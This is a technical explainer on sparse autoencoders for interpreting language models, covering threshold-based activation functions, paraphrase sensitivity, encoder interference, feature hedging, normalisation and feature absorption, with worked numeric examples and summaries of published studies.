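A further experiment on the decoders suggests that much of the damage depends on how strong the penalty is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to choose latents and values for each input. The best L1 decoder was then almost as good as the best Gated decoder, but it came from an SAE with about 99 active latents per input, compared with about 20 for the Gated one.

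A bad encoder direction distorts activation values in a way that rescaling or shifting them cannot fix. In the cat and happy example, the correct cat row was (1, −0.75). Suppose training produced (1, −0.5) instead. A plain post with a cat intensity of 2 still gets a cat value of 2.0, but a cheerful post with the same cat intensity gets 2.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2. Rescaling or shifting would change both values but still leave the plain post below the cheerful one.

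### Training a threshold directly

If a Gated SAE amounts to a threshold, it might be simpler to train the threshold itself. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, did this with the JumpReLU SAE. It has a single encoder path and one learned threshold per latent:

f = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times L0, the number of active latents. An active latent adds λ to the loss whether its value is 3 or 300, so the penalty does not favor smaller values.

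For a single feature, the best threshold can be derived from the loss, though this derivation is not a published result. Suppose that the latent measures the feature's intensity g perfectly. Keeping it active adds λ to the loss, while setting it to zero raises the squared error from 0 to g². Keeping it active therefore gives a lower loss only if g² is greater than λ, so the best threshold θ is √λ. With λ = 0.25, θ is 0.5, and intensities of 5, 1 and 0.4 become 5, 1 and 0. The two larger values are exact, whereas an L1 penalty would have lowered both, but the weakest is still lost.

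The difficulty is that a threshold, like a gate, gives gradient descent no signal on almost any single input. The average over many inputs behaves differently. Among a million inputs, a few hundred might have pre-activations between 2 and 2.01, and raising θ from 2 to 2.01 would switch the latent off on all of them. The average loss therefore changes gradually with θ, and its slope is

(average rise in squared error when the latent switches off at θ − λ) × (density of pre-activations at θ)

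The density is high if many inputs have pre-activations close to the threshold θ. Training lowers θ if switching the latent off on these inputs would add more than λ to the squared error on average, and raises θ if it would add less.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope from the inputs in each batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around θ. The software still computes activation values with the true step and uses the estimated slope only to update the threshold, a method called a straight-through estimator. The estimate is noisy if the window is so narrow that it contains few inputs, and less accurate if the window is wide enough to include inputs too far from the threshold to be informative. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a width of 0.001, on vectors rescaled to have an average squared length of 1.

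### How JumpReLU SAEs compare

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. With the same average number of active latents, the JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed the model's vectors more faithfully than the Gated SAEs. The JumpReLU SAEs matched the TopK SAEs or were slightly better.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they always made up less than 0.06% of the total, or about 80 per SAE.

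Five people rated the interpretability of 405 latents from the three designs, and the designs scored about the same. A language model, Gemini Flash, wrote an explanation of each latent from example texts and the latent's activation values, rounded to a scale from 0 to 10. It used the explanation to predict the latent's value on every token. The average correlation between predicted and true values differed only slightly across the designs.

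This second test is weak evidence about graded values. Gemini Flash made its predictions for the same texts it had used to write the explanations. Also, when a latent is inactive on many tokens in a text, predictions can correlate well with the true values by getting the zeros right, even if they don't rank the active tokens correctly.

### TopK and BatchTopK

The TopK SAEs of Gao and colleagues keep the k largest pre-activations and set the others to zero. Because k fixes the number of active latents, the loss needs only the reconstruction error. Their encoder has no separate bias for each latent.

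To see how the activation functions differ, take one email complaining about a late parcel and apply each of them to the same invented pre-activations, with θ = 2 for every latent and k = 3. (In practice, each SAE would learn its own weights and produce different pre-activations.)

| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Anger | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
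| Parcel | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Money | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Politeness | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| French | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU removes politeness because it is below the threshold. TopK removes money as well, because three other latents are stronger.

A second email threatens legal action and raises more topics. Its pre-activations are 9 for refund, 8 for lawyer, 7 for damage and 6 for anger. Anger has the same pre-activation as in the first email, so ReLU and JumpReLU again give it a value of 6. TopK gives it 0 because it now ranks fourth. Anyone comparing the TopK values would conclude that only the first email is angry.

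Gao and colleagues consider the fixed number of active latents a limitation and would prefer to fix only the average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this by pooling the pre-activations of all n inputs in a training batch and keeping the n × k largest. If the two emails form a batch and k is still 3, the six largest pre-activations are 9, 8, 8, 7, 6 and 6. Anger now has a value of 6 in both emails. The first email has two active latents and the second has four.

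During training, however, a latent's value depends on the other inputs in the batch. Parcel had a pre-activation of 3 in the first email, and BatchTopK would have kept it if the other email had fewer high pre-activations. After training, BatchTopK switches to a JumpReLU function with one fixed threshold for all latents. The threshold is the average, over a number of batches, of the smallest positive value kept in each batch. If those minimums were 6, 5 and 4, the threshold would be 5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that this makes an input's values independent of the rest of the batch.

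A single threshold may be too high for some latents and too low for others. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared the thresholds of BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. BatchTopK's shared threshold was much higher, but it fell as more latents were allowed to fire, while JumpReLU's thresholds rose and became more varied. The paper suggests that this variety helps JumpReLU SAEs when many latents are active, because each latent can have a threshold close to the right value.

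### Reading a value that has passed a threshold

A threshold makes a positive value better evidence that the concept is present. Gao and colleagues tested this with an automatic method that describes each latent by a short pattern of tokens. The patterns covered a share of the latents' activations more than 1.5 times as large in TopK SAEs as in ReLU SAEs, and were only slightly more likely to match text where the latent was inactive. This suggests that TopK latents fire less often for reasons unrelated to their main pattern.

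A feature with a value of zero can still be weakly present, as it can under an L1 penalty. With a threshold of 2, an email with an anger pre-activation of 1.9 gets a value of 0, while an email at 2.1 gets 2.1. This matters especially when adding or averaging values over a document. Ten mildly irritated sentences with pre-activations of 1.9 give a total of 0, while a single sentence at 2.1 in an otherwise calm document gives a total of 2.1.

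Above the threshold, these designs do not subtract a constant, so the ratio of two values is more likely to be right than under an L1 penalty. The ratio can still be wrong, because a JumpReLU latent's value includes its bias, and a wrong bias distorts ratios, as in the earlier anger example. Reconstruction error discourages such mistakes, but *Sparse but Wrong* found that the encoder biases of JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs rise as more latents are allowed to fire. The zero point of the scale may therefore depend partly on the sparsity the SAE's builders chose.

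Gao and colleagues' results suggest caution about using the pre-activations that a TopK SAE discards to recover weak activation values. When they raised k after training, so that more latents counted towards the reconstruction, the error fell slightly at first and then became much worse. The lower-ranked pre-activations were therefore not accurate amounts to add. Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold led to the same problem once more latents than usual were active.

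Training with two values of k at once, such as k and 4k, largely fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at k itself. Gao and colleagues also found that training a ReLU SAE with a light L1 penalty and applying a threshold afterwards sometimes works better than training it with a heavier penalty. Applying the threshold afterwards also leaves the weak values available for inspection.

### What happens when the wording changes

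If small differences in pre-activation determine whether a latent is active, rewording a text could make it inactive. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this on TopK SAEs. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and measured how often a latent active on the original was also active on the paraphrase. They call this the latent's sensitivity. It depends only on whether the latent is active, so a latent whose value fell from 6 to 0.1 would still count as active.

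The main experiments used layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Latents that fired on at least half of inputs almost always survived paraphrasing, but rare latents, which fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, often did not. To find out why, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of k.

| Setting | Sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.645 |
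| k = 64 | 0.591 |
| k = 128 | 0.497 |
| 3,072 latents | 0.575 |
| 6,144 latents | 0.589 |
| 12,288 latents | 0.570 |

Each row averages over the other factor. SAE size made little difference, but raising k lowered the sensitivity of rare latents by about 15 percentage points. Reconstruction, the usual measure of SAE quality, improved even as the rare latents became less reliable.

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to latents having values close to the cut-off. With 12,288 latents and k = 128, the weakest latent kept and the strongest one dropped differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of inputs. Active latents closest to the cut-off disappeared from 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

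But competition between latents may not be the main cause. Raising k also lets in weaker latents, which are easier to lose under any cut-off. When k is large, the cut-off can fall below zero, and then ReLU removes a fading latent before any competitor does. Huang and colleagues ran a similar check on a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, where latents don't compete to stay active. They found the same pattern, with 62% of the latents nearest their thresholds disappearing, compared with 1.5% of those furthest from them.

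In that check, latents that averaged 2.1 above their thresholds on the original texts averaged 1.7 above them on the paraphrases, and latents that averaged 16.5 above averaged 15.5 above. Strong values therefore stayed fairly close to their original size on average. These averages do not show how much individual values changed, or whether the paraphrases ranked in the same order as the original texts.

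Huang and colleagues trained the SAEs on vectors for single tokens but tested them on the average vector of a whole text. People usually read activation values for single tokens, which might be more or less stable than values for averaged vectors. Some rare latents may also respond to a particular wording, in which case it would be correct for them to stop activating when the wording changes.

### Repairing the unstable latents

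Huang and colleagues' fix adds a term to the training loss that uses pairs of texts, each an original and its paraphrase. The term penalises latents that are active on the original if their scores on the paraphrase are not clearly above those of the latents that fell just below the cutoff there. On 856 new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely changed the reconstruction error.

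Simply forcing a wider gap at the cut-off halved the share of inputs with a very small gap, but quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less stable. The repair also did not carry over well to other models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already above 0.9, and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

Some of the gain on GPT-2 probably comes from latents firing more readily in general. In a separate test, the repair raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase from 0.690 to 0.755, but it also raised the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 0.452 to 0.507. The difference, which reflects how well the latents track meaning, hardly changed.

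The repair does not train activation values to stay the same size when a text is paraphrased. The closest measurement is the ratio of rare latents' total contribution on the paraphrase to their total contribution on the original, which rose from 0.735 to 0.791. Latents that stop firing and latents that fire more weakly both lower this ratio, so it can't show how stable the values are for latents that still fire.

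### A γ of 1 is an average

The strongest evidence that separating detection from magnitude gives accurate values is that γ is close to 1. But γ is a single number for the whole SAE, so errors in different latents can cancel out.

Suppose an SAE has two latents, each active alone on half of the inputs, and the true intensity is always 1. When active, one latent always has a value of 1.2 and the other 0.6. The average squared length of the reconstructions is (1.44 + 0.36)/2 = 0.9, and their average dot product with the original vectors is (1.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.9. So γ is 1, even though one latent is 20% too high, the other is 40% too low, and two equally strong features appear to differ by a factor of two.

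## How other features and unequal scales change the reading

An SAE can give badly wrong activation values even without a sparsity penalty, because its encoder measures a feature by taking a dot product with the model's whole activation vector, which also contains all the other active features.

### Interference in the encoder

Let w be a latent's encoder row, and set its bias to zero. Writing the model's vector as a sum of feature directions gives the pre-activation

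w · (x − b) = gᵢ (w · dᵢ) + Σ gⱼ (w · dⱼ)

where the sum covers every other active feature. The first term is the one we want. The sum is interference, to which each other feature contributes its intensity times its overlap with w.

Now suppose that w is the same as the latent's decoder column, which has length one and points exactly along the anger direction. The overlaps are then the cosines between anger and the other features. An email has an anger intensity of 5, and ten other features are active with an intensity of 4 and a cosine of 0.05 each, which means they are about 87 degrees from anger. The anger latent's value is

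5 + 10 × 4 × 0.05 = 7

If the cosines are −0.05 instead, the value is 3. Two equally angry emails could therefore get values of 7 and 3, and an email with no anger could get a value of 2.

These are extreme cases because all ten overlaps have the same sign. If each sign is random, most of the interference cancels out and the typical error is about 0.6. With a hundred other features, the typical error is 2. Random errors can put emails with similar levels of anger in the wrong order. Interference that depends on the topic does more harm because averaging over many emails doesn't remove it. If the features of legal disputes all overlap positively with anger, legal emails will look angrier than they are.

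A trained encoder can avoid some interference by tilting its row, as in the cat and happy example. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a row can easily be perpendicular to the directions of the ten features active in one email, but another email activates a different ten, and no row can avoid every feature. Changing the bias doesn't help much, because subtracting 2 corrects the value of 7 but turns the 3 into a 1.

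### The amortisation gap

Sparse coding, a slower method, keeps the decoder but searches separately for the best short list of values for each input. It adjusts the values step by step, so once the refund latent accounts for part of the vector, that part no longer counts as evidence of anger. An SAE's encoder has only one pass with fixed weights. This is called amortised inference, because the computation spent on training the encoder makes every later input quick to process. The accuracy lost compared with the best search is called the amortisation gap.

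In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that an encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU always has an amortisation gap if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once. Such an encoder gets some intensities wrong even when a search could recover all of them exactly.

The proof starts with only feature A active. Latent B's value should then be zero, so A's contribution to its pre-activation must be zero or negative, which the ReLU turns into zero. If feature B is also active, latent B's pre-activation is B's intensity plus the same contribution from A, because the map is linear. A negative contribution would now make B's value too low, so the contribution must be exactly zero. The same applies to every pair of features, so each latent's row would have to be perpendicular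 to every other feature's direction, which is impossible with more features than dimensions.

The theorem rules out perfect recovery of every possible combination, but it doesn't establish how large the errors are. O'Neill and colleagues note earlier proofs that simple encoders can succeed on most inputs if the features fire at random and the weights start close to the right ones.

One experiment measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. Each method's score was the average correlation between the features' true intensities and the values of the matching latents.

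- When they trained encoders directly on the true intensities, one with an extra hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a standard SAE encoder.
- When they supplied the true decoder, the best method was to start from the SAE's values and improve them separately for each input.
- When each method had to learn everything itself, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE.

With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the gap between the encoders was slightly larger. These correlations directly test whether values track feature intensities, but the data differ from a language model's vectors in important ways. The features fired independently, and the intensities came from a bell curve centred on zero, so half were negative, and a ReLU cannot output negative values. The main comparison also left out TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

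Results on GPT-2 small were less clear. GPT-4o wrote a label for each latent, then used the label to predict which texts activated it. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer, but about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. So sparse coding, which had the most accurate values on synthetic data, was no easier to interpret than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not tuned it well enough. The test covered only whether a latent was active, not how strongly, so it can't show which method's activation strengths are most accurate.

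### Regression dilution

Interference can also make an encoder learn weights that are too small. *Causal Dantzig* (2017), a statistics paper, describes the general effect with a quantity Y that is twice X plus some noise. If we can only measure X with errors and fit a line to the measurements, the slope comes out below 2, because part of the variation in the measurements has nothing to do with Y. Statisticians call this regression dilution, or attenuation. In the simplest case, it multiplies the slope by

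variance of the signal / (variance of the signal + variance of the noise)

Wright and Sharkey, in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, suspect that this effect lowers the values of rare latents, with interference as the noise. The invented example below shows why the effect would be largest for rare latents. A feature has an intensity of 5 whenever it is present, and interference has a variance of 0.4, the same as that of the ten random overlaps above. The last column gives the best straight-line estimate of the intensity when the measurement is exactly 5.

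| Inputs with the feature | Multiplier | Estimated intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 4.85 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 4.32 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 1.94 |

When a feature is rare, most inputs contain only noise, so a small multiplier reduces the error on those inputs but causes a large error on the few that contain the feature. A real encoder should do better, because its threshold can remove most of the noise before it affects the multiplier.

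Dilution scales all of a latent's values by roughly the same factor, so it mainly affects comparisons between common and rare latents. Its size in real SAEs is unclear, and Wright and Sharkey's retraining could not measure it.

### Feature hedging

So far, the latent's decoder column has pointed in the right direction, but if an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, reconstruction error alone can push the column in a wrong one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Feature Hedging* with a single-latent SAE. Its inputs contained two perpendicular features, each with an intensity of 1 when present. The latent learned the first feature correctly when the two were independent, but when the second could appear only with the first, it learned a mixture of about four parts the first feature to one part the second.

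We can reproduce this mixture by calculating the reconstruction error. Call the features "dog" and "poodle", and suppose, as in the experiment, that a quarter of the inputs contain a dog and a fifth of those dogs are poodles. A latent that points exactly along the dog direction misses the poodle feature completely, and its average squared error is 0.050. Turning it slightly towards poodle makes it a little worse on other dogs but better on poodles. The error is lowest, at 0.038, with 0.24 parts of poodle to one part of dog. If the encoder uses the same direction and has no bias, the latent's values are

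| Input | Dog intensity | Poodle intensity | Value of the "dog" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Poodle | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Very typical poodle | 1 | 3 | 1.66 |

The dog intensity is the same in all three cases. The values differ because the latent also measures part of the poodle feature.

When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent learned a negative share of the second one, so its value would fall when both were present. A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent hedging here or in the dog and poodle case, because the mixture didn't make the latent fire on more inputs. The stronger penalty did help when the second feature was only slightly more likely to appear with the first, because a mixed latent would then also fire on the second feature alone.

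Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a real model by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, adding 64 new latents to each, and continuing training. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder column should lose that feature's direction. They compared the changes with those in a copy trained without new latents, and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. They found some hedging at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and far more at 4,096 and below.

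In a separate example, Chanin and colleagues added one latent, which responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to stylesheets and other files. The old latent had probably been giving higher values to stylesheet links than to other links. However, they measured changes in decoder columns, so the effect on activation values could be larger or smaller. Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but worsens feature absorption, in which a specific latent stops a general one from firing.

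### Allowing too few or too many active latents

Hedging can occur even when there is a latent for every feature, if too few latents can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* tested this with five perpendicular features, two of them active on average. The first feature tended to appear with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five features. Another SAE started at this correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. It moved away from the solution during training, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature.

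When features were negatively correlated, the latents took on negative shares of other features. The paper's example is a French poetry latent that contains a small negative amount of Harry Potter. This latent's value would then be too low on a French poem about Harry Potter.

Mixed latents can have a lower reconstruction error than correct ones. In a test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their error at a given number of active latents, which would favour the SAE with mixed latents here. Every latent was mixed at a limit of five. A limit of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct.

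The right number of active latents for a language model is unknown. Latents that mix in the same features should have more similar decoder columns, so the researchers used this similarity as a warning sign. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when the average number of active latents fell below about 200. Text classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best with SAEs near that point. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, which suggests that mixing is common. However, the researchers warn that the similarity measure is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one. There may be no single best setting, because with 750 active latents, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed.

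This advice is in tension with Huang and colleagues' finding that rare latents in GPT-2 small survived paraphrasing less often when more latents could be active. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both could be right. A higher limit on the number of active latents may make latents' directions more accurate but leave more values close to the cut-off.

### Unequal scales

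Two latents can have very different ranges even if both track their features perfectly. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) recorded the highest value of every latent in a set of GPT-2 small SAEs over 17.5 million tokens. These maximums varied so widely that no single cut-off suited all latents, because one latent might never reach it while another almost always did. Gao and colleagues also found large differences in latents' average squared values, and noticed that a single latent's values often cluster around several levels, especially in early layers.

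With ranges this different, a value of 4 could be close to the maximum for politeness and low for anger.

Some labelling methods compare values across latents. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) label a latent using the tokens on which it is among the strongest of all latents. If raw values were compared, a latent with a small range would rarely be among the strongest, even on perfect examples of its concept. Cho and colleagues scale activations by each latent's information gain. This gives the ranking a common unit, but the unit is based on information rather than on the degree of a concept.

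The model's vectors also differ in length. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, reports that their average length is greater in deeper layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 2 and Gemma. If an anger latent has a value of 4 in an early layer and a similar latent has 8 in a late one, the difference may only reflect the longer vectors in the late layer. The post also argues that longer inputs should suffer more from shrinkage. The one-feature formula suggests they should suffer proportionally less, because the constant it subtracts is a smaller share of a large intensity.

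### What normalisation keeps and loses

The simplest normalisation divides every value by one constant for the whole SAE. This can be reversed, and it changes the units but not the order or ratios of the values, so comparisons of size between latents stay the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) normalises the model's vectors for training, then builds the normalisation into the SAE's weights so that the finished SAE works directly on the original vectors.

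Balcells and colleagues divided each latent's values by its maximum and counted the latent as active when it reached 20% of that maximum. Suppose an email has an anger value of 4 and a politeness value of 2, and the maximums are 20 and 5. The normalised values are 0.2 for anger and 0.4 for politeness, so politeness now looks stronger. Normalising doesn't change the order or ratios of values within each latent. But each latent's scale depends on the single text that produced its maximum. If a new text produces an anger value of 40, every earlier normalised anger value halves.

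*Quantiles* replace each active value with the share of the latent's active values that are no higher. Active values of 1, 2, 3 and 40 become 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. One extreme text has little effect, and neither does subtracting a constant from all active values, as long as none falls to zero. Quantiles preserve the order of the values but lose their ratios and the large gap before 40. The calculation should leave out zeros. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens and the zeros are counted, all its active values are above the 99th percentile and look equally extreme.

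Dividing an input vector by its length before it enters the SAE makes each latent's value relative to everything else in the vector. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot-control models, does this after subtracting the vector's mean, and then reads a latent's value as the strength of its feature. Ignoring the mean, suppose that two emails both have an anger intensity of 3, and that the rest of the vector is perpendicular to anger and has a length of 4 in one email and 10 in the other. The normalised anger values are 0.6 and 0.29, so the email with more other content looks calmer even though the anger intensity is the same in both. The normalised value could still be the better measure of what later layers receive, since most language models rescale their vectors before each layer uses them.

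| Method | Order within a latent | Ratios within a latent | Relative size of two latents on one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Latent's maximum | Kept | Kept | Changed |
| Quantile | Kept, apart from ties | Lost | Changed |
| Input length | Can change | Can change | Kept |

The table shows normalisation as a change to existing values. Normalising the inputs before training, as *Beyond Task Success* does, can also change which latents the SAE learns.

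*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* changes the activation function so that every value lies between 0 and 1. During training, added noise pushes active values close to 1. In experiments on GPT-2 small, this largely removed shrinkage and the link between input length and the size of the activation values. But values that are nearly all 0 or 1 carry little information about how strongly a concept is present. The new SAEs also contained some latents with the same direction but different lengths, perhaps because the decoder now had to represent strength with separate latents.

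Even with a well-chosen normalisation, equal values for two latents may not mean that the two concepts are equally strong. If an email has normalised values of 0.4 for politeness and 0.2 for anger, its politeness value is closer to the highest in the sample. But if the sample included furious emails and only mildly polite ones, the email could still be angrier than it is polite.

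## Feature absorption: low or zero values when the concept is present

A latent can have a value of zero on a text that clearly contains its concept, and rescaling can't correct a zero. For example, a latent for words that start with S might fire on "snake" and "sugar" but not on "short". This is called feature absorption, and it happens when a more specific latent, such as one for the word "short", already adds the general feature's direction to the reconstruction, so the general latent can stay off.

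### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are features with perpendicular directions s and t, and that each has an intensity of 1 when present. The word "short" has both features, so its vector is s + t. An SAE can reconstruct this vector exactly in two ways:

| Code | Active latents and values | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s: 1, t: 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Merged | (s + t)/√2: 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

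The merged code is cheaper under either penalty. In a TopK SAE, it also frees a place for another latent.

The general latent must now be off for "short" and on for other S words. An encoder row of s − t does this because its dot product is 1 with s alone and 0 with s + t. The latent's decoder column is still s, so it looks like a clean "starts with S" latent to anyone who checks the column or a sample of the words it fires on.

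Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that it lowers the training loss. They gave the general latent the encoder row s − δt and the specific latent the decoder column t + δs, with δ running from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is exact at every δ, and the L1 penalty falls as δ rises. In their proof, the specific latent's column grows longer than one, which exaggerates the drop in the penalty. With columns of length one, the two activation values add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. An L0 penalty falls only at δ = 1, because both latents are active until then.

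The proof assumes that the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Otherwise, the merged latent would add "starts with S" to inputs that don't have it. Many pairs of concepts meet this condition. For example, every poodle is a dog, and every comma is a punctuation mark.

According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), such pairs are unstable in an optimal SAE, and absorption stabilises them by making the two latents mutually exclusive. An accurate label for the general latent would then be "starts with S, except for words that have their own latent". *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that absorption can correspond to partial minima of the loss, where training may settle, and proposes that this is why careful training doesn't remove absorption.

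### Absorption with graded features

Unlike first letters, anger comes in degrees, so this example uses anger as the general feature and a legal threat as the specific one. Suppose every threat in the training data came with anger, and the threat latent has absorbed one unit of anger. The anger latent's encoder row is then the anger direction minus the threat direction. If threats always have an intensity of 1, the anger latent's value on a threatening email is the anger intensity minus 1, or zero if that is negative.

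| Email | Anger intensity | Legal threat | Anger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grumble | 0.8 | No | 0.8 |
| Angry complaint | 1.5 | No | 1.5 |
| Mild threat | 0.8 | Yes | 0 |
| Furious threat | 1.5 | Yes | 0.5 |

The furious threat has almost twice the anger intensity of the grumble but a lower anger value. Absorption can reverse the order of two inputs even when their intensities are far apart, whereas the L1 penalty in the earlier two-feature example could do so only when they were close. Absorption also gives the mild threat the same anger value as an email with no anger.

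The anger values are exactly right for emails without threats, so a user who checked the latent only on those emails would have no reason to distrust it. If the intensity of the threat also varies, the anger value becomes the intensity of the anger minus that of the threat, so a stronger threat makes the email look calmer.

### Toy models

Chanin and colleagues produced both full and partial absorption in an SAE with four latents. The inputs were built from four perpendicular features, each with an intensity of 1 when present. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one of the rare features occur only with the common one. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever both were present, and the rare feature's latent represented a mixture of the two.

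When they let the common feature's intensity vary slightly, absorption became partial:

| Common feature | Rare feature | Value of common latent | Value of rare latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These values fit the anger calculation, except that the rare latent supplies 0.78 units of the common feature instead of 1. Subtracting 0.78 from 1.00 and 0.90 gives 0.22 and 0.12, and subtracting it from 0.75 gives a negative number. The rare latent's value also fits, since √(1 + 0.78²) is 1.27. A full unit would have been too much whenever the common feature was weaker than 1.

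Absorption can occur even if the rare feature sometimes appears without the common one. When it did so 5% of the time, the common feature's latent had a value of 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when only the common feature was, although that feature's true intensity was 1 in both cases.

Absorption doesn't depend on an L1 penalty either. In a slightly larger toy model, a BatchTopK SAE showed a clear absorption pattern. Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on active latents therefore removes shrinkage, but training still favors absorption.

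### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a task with easily checked answers, identifying a word's first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the model's vector at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries that predicts whether the word starts with that letter. They compared the probes with latents from JumpReLU SAEs of two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, in the public Gemma Scope collection. They also trained their own SAEs on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

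Most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched the probe, but no Gemma Scope SAE detected first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words that began with their letter. With many active latents, they missed fewer of these words but fired on more words that began with other letters.

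One SAE on layer 3 had a good "starts with S" latent that did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder column had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its value was about five times as large, so it added roughly as much of the S direction as the main latent usually does.

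The researchers ablated each latent in turn, setting it to zero, to check whether the model used this contribution. They measured how far the model's score for the letter S dropped relative to its scores for other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the relative score by more than 6, compared with well under 0.5 for any other latent. When they first removed the S direction from the "short" latent's column, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that this word starts with S, even though the latent labeled "starts with S" had a value of zero.

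To count such cases, they looked for words whose first letter the probe classified correctly but every latent for that letter missed. They counted such a word as absorbed if the largest ablation effect of any latent exceeded the second largest by at least 1.0 and the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words starting with the letter that the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active latents, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Every SAE they tested had some absorption, including those trained with an L1 penalty and with TopK.

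The true rate is probably higher, because this method misses cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

The study is good evidence that latents can miss concepts that are present, since a word either starts with S or doesn't. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how often absorption makes activation values rank texts incorrectly by how strongly they express a concept.

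### From ablation to contributions along a probe

Chanin and colleagues also outlined a measure that doesn't need ablation. For a probe direction p, latent i's share of the concept in the vector x is

fᵢ (dᵢ · p) / (x · p)

where fᵢ is the latent's activation value and dᵢ is now its decoder column. Suppose that x · p is 5 for the word "short". If the "short" latent has a value of 40 and its column has a cosine of 0.12 with p, it contributes 4.8, or 96% of the total. On an ordinary S word, a main latent with a value of 8 and a cosine of 0.6 would contribute the same 4.8. (The activation values are invented, but the ratios match the case above.)

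*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight SAE tests, uses a measure of this type. The measure works at every layer, detects partial absorption, and can combine the contributions of several absorbing latents. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, consider it more consistent across layers than ablation. (Lower absorption scores are better, although a chart in their paper describes higher scores as better.) Unlike ablation, however, the measure doesn't show that the model uses a latent's contribution along the probe direction.

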